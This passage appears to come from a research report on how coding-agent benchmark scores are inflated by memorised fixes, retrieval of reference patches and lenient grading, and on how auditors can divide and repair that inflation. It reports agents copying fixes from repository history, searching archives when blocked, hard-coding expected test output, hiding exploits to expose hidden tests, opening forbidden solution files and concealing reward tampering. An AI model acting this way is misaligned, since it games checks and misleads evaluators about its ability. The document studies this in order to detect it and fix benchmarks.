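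| Issue and file list; at least one | 83.6% / 82.4% | 68.6% / 59.8% | 87.2% / 81.7% | 74.0% / 70.0% |

The paper's main figures come from the first row. The models did about three times as well on Verified as on SWE-rebench, and "almost 6 times" as well as on BeetleBox, although the ratio in the table is closer to five. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models have probably seen the Verified tasks.

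Unequal difficulty is a serious alternative explanation. Naming every changed file is harder when a fix changes several, and the study doesn't report how many files the fixes change. When Claude 3.5 found at least one of the right files, it found all of them about nine times in ten on Verified but less than three times in ten on BeetleBox, probably because more BeetleBox fixes span several files. If naming one correct file is enough to count as a success, the gap with BeetleBox shrinks to less than twofold.

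The gap with the January 2025 tasks disappears when the models are given a file list and need only one correct file. Those tasks are newer than the November 2024 training cutoff that the study gives for its models. The models still did worse on the September tasks, but there were only 50. The result that holds up best is the roughly twofold gap when the models had to produce a file path without a list to choose from. That again shows that the models know how these projects are organized, but they may or may not also know the fixes.

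Models can also succeed without the context by learning regularities in a data set. In Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), *Beyond Accuracy*, a tiny model learned to write database queries without ever seeing the databases' column names, which differed from the words in the questions. On new questions, again without the column names, it got 93.5% of the table and column names right. It couldn't have memorized these questions, so it must have learned which synonyms the data set tended to use. So a high score on a missing-context test is a reason to suspect that a model memorized the test items, but it isn't proof.

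### Disguising a familiar project

Chen and colleagues tried to make memory less useful while keeping the task the same. Their software shows the agent a disguised version of the repository. The software rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, changes the order of definitions, and rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's QuerySet, for instance, might become LedgerSuite. It translates the agent's commands back, so the original tests can still be used for grading.

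| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points | Drop from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others because Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Rewording the issue didn't change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so any recall doesn't seem to depend much on the issue's exact wording.

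A disguise can also make a task harder for an agent with no memory of it, because a name like "QuerySet" describes a set of database queries, while "LedgerSuite" is misleading. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 19 passes (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The same proportional effect as on the older set would have removed only four or five passes, and chance could hide a difference that small. The number of steps is more informative. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's steps by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones.

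The drop probably does reflect lost familiarity, then, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model had memorized the answers. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 steps in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and it submitted the same patch both times. Across the study, agents used most of the extra steps to find and read code. Some failures may also come from the 250-step limit per task, since DeepSeek's average rose from 46 steps to 100. A model that remembers the idea behind a fix could still recognize the bug under new names, so this method can miss recall as well as overstate it.

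### Details that the task never mentioned

A decisive detail missing from the task's materials, such as the wording of the scikit-learn warning, is much better evidence about a particular pass. Many tests in SWE-bench Verified require such details. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

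They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, the tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original fix repaired all three. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

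*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts the 59.4% into about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed.

A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` has an advantage that programming skill can't replace. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models through cases like this, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

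One of the 31 is a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task never explicitly asks for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it. OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, which mention the parameter, so the model could have known about it without having seen the benchmark.

Recall is the most likely explanation here, because a model that had just read the release notes would have known the version and had no reason to write "maybe". But OpenAI published only a few sentences of the reasoning and doesn't say what the agent could access, so an auditor would need the complete run record to rule out retrieval.

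The auditor also has to consider that the model may have guessed the name. `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and OpenAI accepts that some models might choose it. The auditor can check how often models trained before the fix choose the same name. If they never do, a guess is unlikely.

Each of the other 30 tasks needs the same examination, but OpenAI doesn't publish the records for those tasks or say how many attempts GPT-5.2 had. If all 31 passes depended on recall, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of a score on the 500 tasks, but the one published example can't establish that they all did.

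Scores have risen a lot since then. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) gives the top SWE-bench Verified score on the evaluation site vals.ai as 97.00% in September 2026, which leaves 15 failures. If the site used the same tasks and tests, the leading agent must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found defective. Perhaps the reviewers were too pessimistic and many of the missing details can be guessed. Otherwise, the agent must have recalled or retrieved many of them. The score can't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI had already stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July.

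### Comparing old and fresh tasks

A lower score on fresh tasks doesn't measure how much recall contributed to the old score. GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks in the study by Chen and colleagues, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the old repositories lowered the model's score by only 11.2 points, and part of that drop was probably due to losing ordinary familiarity with the repositories. The disguise may leave some recall intact, but much of the gap is likely to come from the newer tasks being harder or less clearly described.

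A second model can help to separate difficulty from memory. Suppose model A's training ended after the old tasks became public but before the fresh ones did, and model B's training ended before either. Then

memory effect ≈ (A's old score − A's fresh score) − (B's old score − B's fresh score)

If A's score drops by 30 points on the fresh tasks and B's drops by 22, about 8 points of A's drop may be due to memory. This assumes that any extra difficulty in the fresh tasks lowers both scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much weaker. The method is nearly useless for SWE-bench, because a model old enough never to have seen the fixes would solve very few of the tasks. It should work better for SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, still add tasks.

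### The EVMbench dispute

EVMbench shows how much we can conclude from dates. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released it in February 2026. It tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often control large sums of money. The benchmark contains 120 security flaws from 40 code bases, taken from public contests where human auditors compete to find flaws. In one part, the agent has to detect the flaws, and in another it has to exploit them. The agents had no internet access.

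Two weeks later, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that closing the network prevents retrieval but doesn't address training data. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin gives May 2025 as the training cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so the models had probably seen many of the audit reports. The benchmark includes a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter its files out of future training data, but this can't remove reports that models have already seen.

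OpenZeppelin argues entirely from dates, which show that the models could have seen the reports but not that any model recalled one. It concedes that exposure wouldn't necessarily let a model find a flaw immediately. The company sells security audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the dates.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) estimate that about 36 of the benchmark's 40 code bases date from before August 2025. To test whether agents already knew the answers, they collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026 for comparison and asked agents to find the flaw behind each one.

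| Agent | Flaws detected, EVMbench | Flaws detected, 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high effort) | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30.0% |

At its other three effort settings, GPT-5.3-Codex also scored about twice as high on the fresh attacks as on EVMbench, so seven of the eight agent set-ups did better on the fresh attacks. If memory had been the main source of the EVMbench scores, the fresh scores should have been lower. But the two sets aren't equally difficult. Each fresh attack involves one flaw serious enough that someone stole money through it, while an EVMbench code base contains three flaws on average, some of them subtle. The result is evidence against a large memory effect but doesn't rule one out.

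The exploitation results point the other way. The best agent scored 61.1% on EVMbench, but none of the five agents managed a profitable attack on any of the 22 fresh cases. Peng and colleagues also made the task much harder, however, by requiring agents to work with a copy of the real blockchain, without hints, and end with a net profit. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that the agents had memorized EVMbench answers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say they have no direct evidence of memorization.

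A better comparison would use old and new audits within EVMbench, where the format and grading are the same, but only about four code bases are new enough. OpenZeppelin reviewed audits from after August 2025 and disputes four of the flaws listed there. One supposedly lets an attacker drain deposits by pushing a calculation below zero, but the version of the programming language in use automatically stops any such calculation. If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent gets credit for reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, and this grading error affects the tasks that models are least likely to recall from training.

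EVMbench scores could partly reflect recall, but nobody has shown that they do or estimated how much. Someone with the run records could check whether agents name a flaw before reading the relevant code, or repeat distinctive wording from the published audit report.

### Reciting an answer and using it

A perfect recitation shows that the model could have used its memory in a real run, but not that it did. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to tell the difference by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions, with only the issue text. Song assumes that a recalled answer is the same every time, while a derived answer varies. The nine tasks include the three from OpenAI's published examples.

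On the two Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. The patches were identical or very close to the reference patch, and the model passed both tasks every time in separate runs with the repository. On the astropy task, it analyzed the problem and wrote five different patches, and it never passed in the runs with the repository. The two results don't conflict, because this model was newer than the one OpenAI had questioned. Still, a successful memory probe on one version of a model doesn't guarantee that the next version will pass.

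Song reports that the method separated recall from reasoning perfectly, but the sample doesn't justify much confidence. Both Django fixes are tiny, and a good programmer might write the same two lines every time. Most agents fail the control tasks, so the supposedly recalled tasks were also easier. Repeating the test on easy fresh tasks would show whether identical answers indicate memory.

A model's failure to recite the answer proves even less, because the model may need a different prompt, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce long passages. It may also remember where a fix goes without remembering its wording. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on older language benchmarks, and its quiz found between 3 and 13 times as much contamination as asking the models to reproduce the text. The true level was unknown, so the quiz may have overestimated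 it, but the gap shows that the result depends strongly on the test used.

### Detectors that disagree

Instead of asking the model questions, other methods measure the probability it assigns to a passage, on the theory that this should be higher for text from its training data. Many commercial providers don't release these probabilities, so the methods only work on open models or with rough substitutes for them.

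Contamination detectors also perform poorly when researchers know which text the model was trained on. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) tested several detectors on Pythia-12b, an open model with public training data. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a passage from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing gives 50%. Across nine kinds of text, the detectors scored between 47% and 54%. They may do better on a famous bug fix that appears in hundreds of copies, but an auditor would have to show that before relying on them.

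Contamination detectors often disagree when it isn't known whether a model trained on the benchmark. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) applied five detection methods to eight benchmarks with GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and found no strong agreement among the methods. An auditor who tries several detectors and reports only the one that found contamination could therefore make almost any benchmark look contaminated.

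Even when a detector correctly finds contamination, the contamination may not have affected the score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared benchmarks with the data that several models had trained on. In two sets of commonsense questions, COPA and SIQA, its detectors marked up to about half of the items as contaminated, but the contamination had no meaningful effect on any model's performance.

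## Dividing an overstatement among several causes

Several causes can raise a score at once. To find out how much each contributed, an auditor usually removes one, sees how far the score drops, and repeats this with the next. The separate drops rarely add up to the total overstatement, because one cause can replace another or depend on it.

### Why the order of removal matters

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts 100 old tasks under four combinations of access and grading, and then 100 fresh tasks that seem comparable.

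| Tasks | Access | Grading | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Open | Original | 80 |
| Old | Sealed | Original | 68 |
| Old | Open | Stricter | 74 |
| Old | Sealed | Stricter | 60 |
| Fresh | Sealed | Stricter | 50 |

On the old tasks, sealing and stricter grading together remove 20 passes. There are two correct ways to divide these between retrieval and lenient grading, depending on which fix the auditor applies first. If the auditor seals first, the score falls from 80 to 68 and then to 60, which assigns 12 points to retrieval and 8 to lenient grading. If the auditor tightens the grading first, the score falls from 80 to 74 and then to 60, which assigns 14 points to retrieval and 6 to lenient grading.

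They differ because stricter grading removes more passes when the agent can't copy the reference patches. In the open run, the agent copies the fix for some tasks, and those patches pass however strict the tests are. In the sealed run, it has to write its own patches for those tasks, and some are wrong in ways that only the stricter tests detect.

The grades for individual tasks show where this happens. The simplest pattern that fits the totals is the following.

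| Number of tasks | Open, original | Sealed, original | Open, stricter | Sealed, stricter | What the credit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Neither |
| 12 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Access to the fix |
| 6 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Lenient grading |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Either one |
| 20 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | No credit |

The order of removal matters only for the two tasks in the fourth row. The agent can get credit for them in two ways and loses it only when the auditor has removed both, so the auditor attributes the lost credit to whichever one was removed second.

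One way to settle this is to average the two orders:

retrieval = ½ × [(80 − 68) + (74 − 60)] = 13

lenient grading = ½ × [(80 − 74) + (68 − 60)] = 7

These add up to 20, because the average gives each cause half of the two disputed tasks. Game theorists call an average over all possible orders the Shapley value. It also works for three causes, but the auditor then needs scores for eight combinations of conditions.

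The average divides the total fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular change. For example, sealing would lower the score under the present grader by 12 points, not 13. If the auditor has the grades for each task, it seems more informative to report 12 points for retrieval alone, 6 for grading alone and 2 that either could account for.

With 100 tasks, chance can matter much more than the order. A sealed run is a new set of attempts, so some results will probably change in each direction. If 16 tasks went from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass, the net fall would still be 12, but a rough 95% interval would run from 4 to 20. Regrading the same patches adds much less noise, because the agent doesn't run again. The coding-model developer Poolside ran each agent benchmark four times for its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) and averaged the results, because single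 runs can vary so much. Repeats are even more useful in an audit, because it subtracts one noisy score from another.

### The last ten points

The remaining gap, from 60 on the old tasks to 50 on the fresh ones, is harder to interpret. The agent couldn't look up the fix in either run, and the grading was equally strict. Recall could have raised only the old score, but the two sets of tasks might also differ in difficulty. If the fresh tasks are 4 points harder for this model, recall added 6 points to the old score, but if they are 5 points easier, it added 15.

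Two sets of tasks described as "comparable" may still differ. An auditor can match them by programming language, length of fix and human ratings of difficulty, but one set may have clearer descriptions, and the model may know the older projects better.

The two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison is also less precise than one between two runs on the same tasks. With 100 tasks in each set, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −4 to 24 points, which includes zero. In this example, the auditor can't assign the last 10 points to recall and should report them as an unexplained gap.

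### Memory in place of lookup

A sealed run can understate how much of the score is unearned, because an agent without web access may recall answers from memory instead. Suppose that the agent in the example copied the fix in 30 of its 80 open passes. In the sealed run with the original grading, it fails 12 of those 30 tasks and passes the other 18, working out 10 of the fixes and recalling 8. The score falls by only 12 points, but 20 of the original passes (the 12 lost and the 8 recalled) depended on having the answer available online or in memory.

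Lookup can hide recall in the same way. Suppose the agent also attempts the fresh tasks in an open run with stricter grading and passes 72 of them, compared with 74 of the old tasks. The gap is only 2 points because the agent can look up the new fixes as well as the old ones. An auditor who made only this comparison might conclude that the training data hardly mattered. The 10-point gap appears only when the auditor seals both runs.

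The real figures are consistent with a lot of substitution. Dan and colleagues caught a model copying 351 fixes. When it tried those tasks again without GitHub, it passed 237 and failed 114. The share of the 237 that it passed by recalling the fix is unknown. If it were a fifth, for example, the number of passes that depended on having the answer would rise from 114 to about 161.

An auditor can narrow this down by examining only the tasks where the agent copied the fix in the open run and passed again in the sealed run. In the invented example there are 18, few enough for a person to read every patch and run record. If the agent used a decisive detail that was missing from the task's materials, that suggests recall. A successful memory probe is weaker evidence of recall. If the agent reproduced the bug and tried two wrong repairs before finding the right one, it more likely derived the fix.

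Agents can also switch to another lookup route when one is closed. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that after Poolside removed the later commits from its task environments, agents tried to download the project from GitHub instead. When the team blocked GitHub, agents searched web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Not every attempt succeeded, but an auditor who had closed only the repository's history might have seen a small drop in the score and concluded that few passes depended on published fixes. The auditor should close every known route at once and treat in-run retrieval as a single cause. Dividing that cause by route would again make each route's share depend on the order in which the routes are closed.

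### Passes that need two causes at once

Some passes depend on two causes together, so the drops in score from removing each cause separately add up to more than the drop from removing both. Jain reports that one agent obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they expected. If the rest of the patch was wrong, this pass needed both access to the tests and tests weak enough to accept a hard-coded message. Either sealing off the tests or grading more strictly would remove the pass, so an auditor who made each change separately and added the results would count it twice.

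Comparing the sum of the separate falls with the combined fall can therefore reveal that the causes interact. In the worked example, sealing alone removes 12 points and stricter grading alone removes 6. Their sum is 18, two less than the combined fall of 20, so the agent could have earned some credit through either cause alone. If the sum were above 20, some passes would have needed both causes. But a sum of exactly 20 wouldn't prove that the causes were independent, because tasks the agent could pass through either cause can offset tasks that needed both.

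Recall and retrieval can also combine in this way. A model may recognize the benchmark, or know that a fix exists without remembering it, and either can prompt it to search. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and then looked for the benchmark's answers.

The auditor should still count such a pass only once, as retrieval, and note that memory guided the search. The agent would fail the task in a sealed run, and it might not pass in a similar way on a task the model had never seen.

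The agent's first search can show whether it used memory, as the pull request number did in the Qwen Team's example. The agent needs no memory to write a query that only repeats the issue's title.

### Training that teaches a model to search

A model can learn to look for answers without learning the answers themselves. This can happen in reinforcement learning, which makes the steps in a model's successful attempts more likely. Poolside describes the method it used for its released models. The model makes several attempts at each task, and apart from small penalties for errors, the only reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

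advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the other attempts

Longer attempts count for more in the average. The same advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including its commands.

Suppose the model finds the fix in the repository's history in one of eight attempts and passes, while the other seven attempts fail. The passing attempt's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. Training reinforces the command that opened the history as strongly as any real programming in the same attempt. If this happens on enough tasks, the model learns to search the history, even if it never sees the same fix twice.

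Something like this seems to have happened to Laguna M.1, Poolside's larger model. Over a weekend, a training run gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro and reached about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. Adams and colleagues don't say whether they mean 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score, so the model could have started at about 44% or about 53%. No other benchmark showed a matching gain. The environments still contained the later commits, and the agent was finding the reference patches there.

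The released model scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Pro after Poolside removed those commits. Poolside also checked the evaluation runs with an automated judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating. The gap of about 15 points is not a reliable measure of the inflation, because the released model was probably not the same version as the one that scored 64%.

Training contamination could also explain a sudden gain on one benchmark. If the fixes for SWE-bench Pro had entered the training data, the score could have risen only there. The run records are better evidence of a shortcut, because they show the agent searching the history and opening the commit that contained the fix. A learned habit of searching should also raise scores on other benchmarks with the same weakness. Adams and colleagues found that weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and to a lesser extent in SWE-bench Multilingual.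 They don't name the benchmarks that showed no gain, so it is hard to know whether those were better protected.

Xiaomi's developers saw such behaviour grow when, while working on their model MiMo-V2-Flash, they trained a different model, Qwen3-32B, in SWE-bench environments that still held the future fixes. Qwen3-32B used commands that list commits from every branch more often as training went on. The developers' count of these commands includes any attempts that found nothing, but it connects the behaviour to training more directly than Poolside's weekend jump does.

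Training is the cause in both cases, but neither is training contamination, because the model got the answers from the repository during the run. When dividing an overstated score, the auditor should assign these points to retrieval. A developer who trained a model to look up a benchmark's answers can still truthfully state that the benchmark was not in the training data.

### Errors that lower the score

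Errors that make a score too low can hide part of an overstatement. Dan and colleagues recorded the main defect in each of the 480 SWE-bench Pro tasks they repaired or discarded.

| Effect of the main defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions could fail, because of unstated requirements, contradictory instructions or faulty grading | 403 |
| The task was too easy, because of weak tests or instructions that gave away part of the answer | 56 |
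| Other | 21 |

The audits were better at finding unfair tests than weak ones, so the true numbers of each may be closer than the audits suggest. An agent could still lose credit for good work on many tasks, gain unearned credit on others, and end up with a score that looks about right.

In the invented example, suppose the stricter tests wrongly rejected 5 correct patches in the sealed run. The agent should then have received 65 passes in that run instead of 60, and sealing and fair grading would have caused a fall of 15 points instead of 20. The auditor should check for wrongly rejected patches before dividing the fall among causes, because otherwise some of the credit counted as unearned will be for correct work.

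### Counting runs that used an exploit

An auditor who can't repeat a test must decide how to count the runs in which the agent used an exploit. In the invented example, the agent passed 80 of the 100 old tasks in the open run. It copied the fix in 30 of those and used no exploit in the other 50. The three usual rules give very different scores.

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Calculation | Score | What it assumes about them |
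|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50 of 100 | 50% | The agent would have passed none without copying |
| Discard | 50 of 70 | 71% | The agent would have passed them as often as the others |
| Count as successes | 80 of 100 | 80% | The agent would have passed all of them |

In the sealed run, the agent passed 18 of the 30 tasks again, for a score of 68%. None of the three rules gives that figure, although discarding comes close in this case.

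Counting the runs as failures is reasonable if the score should show how often the agent completes a task within the rules. But the resulting score often understates the agent's ability, because agents look up answers they don't need, as Opus 4.8 apparently did for most of the fixes it copied in Cursor's study. Counting the runs as successes leaves the reported score uncorrected.

Discarding runs usually biases the score, because the runs an auditor discards aren't a random sample. Agents may search mainly when a task is hard, as most of the models in Gui's sealed runs did. In that case, discarding the runs with searches leaves an easier set of tasks and a score that is too high.

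METR (2026) had to choose among these rules when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. For example, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

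| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A few long tasks have a large effect on the result. According to The Decoder, a news site, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

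METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Cheating may have raised those scores too, but correcting for it would only strengthen that conclusion. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

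Repeating only the affected tasks is often better than any of the three rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example from BrowseComp. In a multi-agent test, an improved detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, the detector flagged 3 more answers, which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

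Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each lost three answers. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 answers wrong in the first test, that score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. The choice of rule made little difference here, but it would matter more on a benchmark where the agent had copied a third of its answers.

Repeating only the flagged tasks can still make the score slightly too high. If an agent searches only after its own attempt has failed, the repeat gives it a second chance to solve the task honestly, while tasks it failed without searching are not repeated. Repeating the whole set several times under sealed conditions avoids this but takes more compute.

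### When to report a range or "undetermined"

A range is useful when the evidence narrows the answer but doesn't determine a single value. In the worked example, the auditor can use the measured scores to assign 12 to 14 points to retrieval and 6 to 8 to lenient grading. These ranges reflect only the order in which the causes are corrected, so the auditor should also report the sampling error. With only the open run and its records, the range for the agent's score without copying would be 50% to 80%. The sealed run would justify replacing that range with an estimate near 68%.

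Some ranges are too wide to help with a decision. A time horizon between 11 and more than 270 hours could describe a model much like its competitors or one far ahead of them. The auditor should then report the result as undetermined, give the estimate under each rule, and explain why the estimates differ. Quoting only the lowest or highest would hide how much the answer depends on the counting rule.

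A single pass is undetermined if the evidence fits two causes about equally well. For GPT-5.2's `edit_only` parameter, recall is more likely than lookup, but an auditor shouldn't count it as a confirmed case of recall without the full run record. A useful entry also names what would settle the question, such as the missing log or a sealed repeat.

Sometimes an auditor knows what an agent did but not whether the benchmark should allow it. In a Terminal-Bench task to reconstruct a program that draws a three-dimensional scene, Adams and colleagues saw an agent search for similar problems and find a program called smallpt on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task but wasn't a direct copy of it, and relating a new problem to a solved one is an ordinary programming skill. They decline to dismiss the run as cheating. An auditor with many such runs should report the score both with and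 without them, because reading the logs more closely won't show what the benchmark ought to reward.

Dividing the undecided passes in the same proportions as the settled ones would usually overstate retrieval. Suppose an auditor has traced 30 passes to retrieval and 2 to recall, and can't decide between the two for another 10. A proportional split would assign about 9 of the 10 to retrieval. But a lookup normally leaves a line in the run record and recall usually doesn't, so if the logs are complete, an undecided pass is more likely to be recall than a settled one is.

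## Matching the remedy to the cause

Once an auditor knows where the unearned credit came from, the benchmark's maintainers can choose a fix. Most fixes address only one or two causes, and several can introduce new errors.

| Remedy | Removes | Leaves | May worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Recall | Retrieval, lenient grading, tampering | Task quality, if nobody screens the new tasks |
| Private tasks | Recall and retrieval, while the code stays private | Lenient grading, tampering | Outsiders' ability to check the score |
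| Filtering training data | Recall, in future models only | Everything else | Useful knowledge, if the filter drops whole projects |
| Sealed runs | Retrieval | Recall, lenient grading, most tampering | Tasks that need the web; some agents forge what they can't download |
| Stricter tests | Lenient grading | Retrieval, recall of a whole fix, tampering | The advantage of recall and retrieval, if the tests demand unstated details |
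| Clean-container grading | Tampering outside the patch | Forgeries inside the patch, and every other cause | Honest work that relies on undeclared software |
| Instructions not to cheat | Some shortcut exploitation | Recall, lenient grading, agents that ignore the rule | Possibly the search for shortcuts, by drawing attention to them |
| Changing training rewards | Some learned habits of taking shortcuts | Recall, lenient grading | Concealment, if a detector decides the penalty |

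Filtering by canary string can miss SWE-bench fixes. OpenAI advises benchmark builders to password-protect their files and model developers to filter out anything that contains a canary string. But the fixes also appear in the projects' own repositories and release notes, where nobody had a reason to put a canary. GPT-5.2 apparently learned about the `edit_only` parameter from such release notes.

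Sealing is effective against retrieval, but it can make some tasks unusable. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, found that a Qwen3.8-27B agent with the default access used the history or the web to get around the task in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-Bench Pro, which raised its pass rate from 50.0% to 65.0%. The audit found no such cases in isolated runs, but isolation also stopped a few reference patches from passing. Dropping those tasks and some with unrelated defects left 483 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

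### Stricter tests that favour memory

A stricter test makes the score more accurate only if it checks for things the task actually requires. Test writers usually check a new test against the reference patch, so they can easily require a detail that the task description never mentions. Such a test favours agents that remember or copy the fix. OpenAI reported evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass tests that required unstated details.

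Dan and colleagues dealt with such tests by adding the missing requirement to the instructions and leaving the tests as they were. One task, for the security scanner vuls, was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name couldn't be read, agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No configuration had ever passed. After the engineers stated that the ".app" ending must be removed, all five systems in the comparison passed. To check each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. The edit was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

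A benchmark's own instructions can also reveal part of the tests or the solution, which was the main defect in 22 tasks. In one task, the instructions told the agent which block of which function to update. Such hints make a task easier for every agent, and neither a sealed run nor a memory probe would detect them.

Varying the inputs is safer than adding requirements. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses public test suites, so an agent could hard-code their expected outputs. It therefore also grades some tasks on altered tests, such as tests for the Ethereum blockchain with different account balances. Memorized or copied outputs fail these tests, but a program that implements the specification still passes, even if the model recalled the whole program from training.

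### Telling agents not to cheat

Dreadnode's experiment on Cybench found that instructions reduce cheating but don't end it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured the effect of instructions without a judge. The researchers put the reference solution and hidden tests for 89 terminal tasks in a folder named "admin", and monitoring software recorded every access to these files. Five agents attempted each task under five sets of instructions.

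With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of its runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered the first two rates to 15.9% and 25.0%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. That rise could be chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs, but there is no sign that the request helped with Gemini. When the instruction named solution and test files, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped opening the planted files. Gemini still opened them in 16.3% of runs after an explicit order not to read the folder.

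The specific instructions worked best, but a maintainer who knows about a leaked file can delete it, so Roth and colleagues treat the general request as the realistic case. Exact wording can also leave loopholes. In one task, GLM-5.2 ran the planted solution and then reasoned that the rule forbade reading the files, not running them.

### Changing what training rewards

Unlike instructions, which apply to one test, training shapes what a model does in every test. Poolside's model learned to search the repository's history because training rewarded any pass, however the model got it. One remedy, which *Arctic-SWE* used, is to close the same routes during training as during testing. Another is to penalize runs that a detector flags as cheating.

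The first remedy seems safer because the second relies on a detector. A shortcut that the detector misses still earns the full reward, so training may favour shortcuts that are harder to detect. Dan and colleagues cite research in which models tampered with their rewards during training and concealed it. Neither remedy removes a fix that the model has already memorized.

### Checking that a repair worked

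Luo and colleagues followed three tasks through repair and found that replaying the old exploit is not enough to show that a leak is closed. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, they blocked the command that had revealed a protected commit. The command failed when replayed, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container. In seven new attempts, one agent found and read it. After the team removed the copy, two models produced one legitimate pass in further runs and never accessed the protected material.

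In another task, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and three models had downloaded the published description from different repositories. Blocking one address would have left the others, so the team cut off external access. In three new attempts per model, only Fable 5 passed, and only once. That pass shows that the repaired task can be solved honestly. If no agent had passed, it would have been unclear whether the repair had broken the task.

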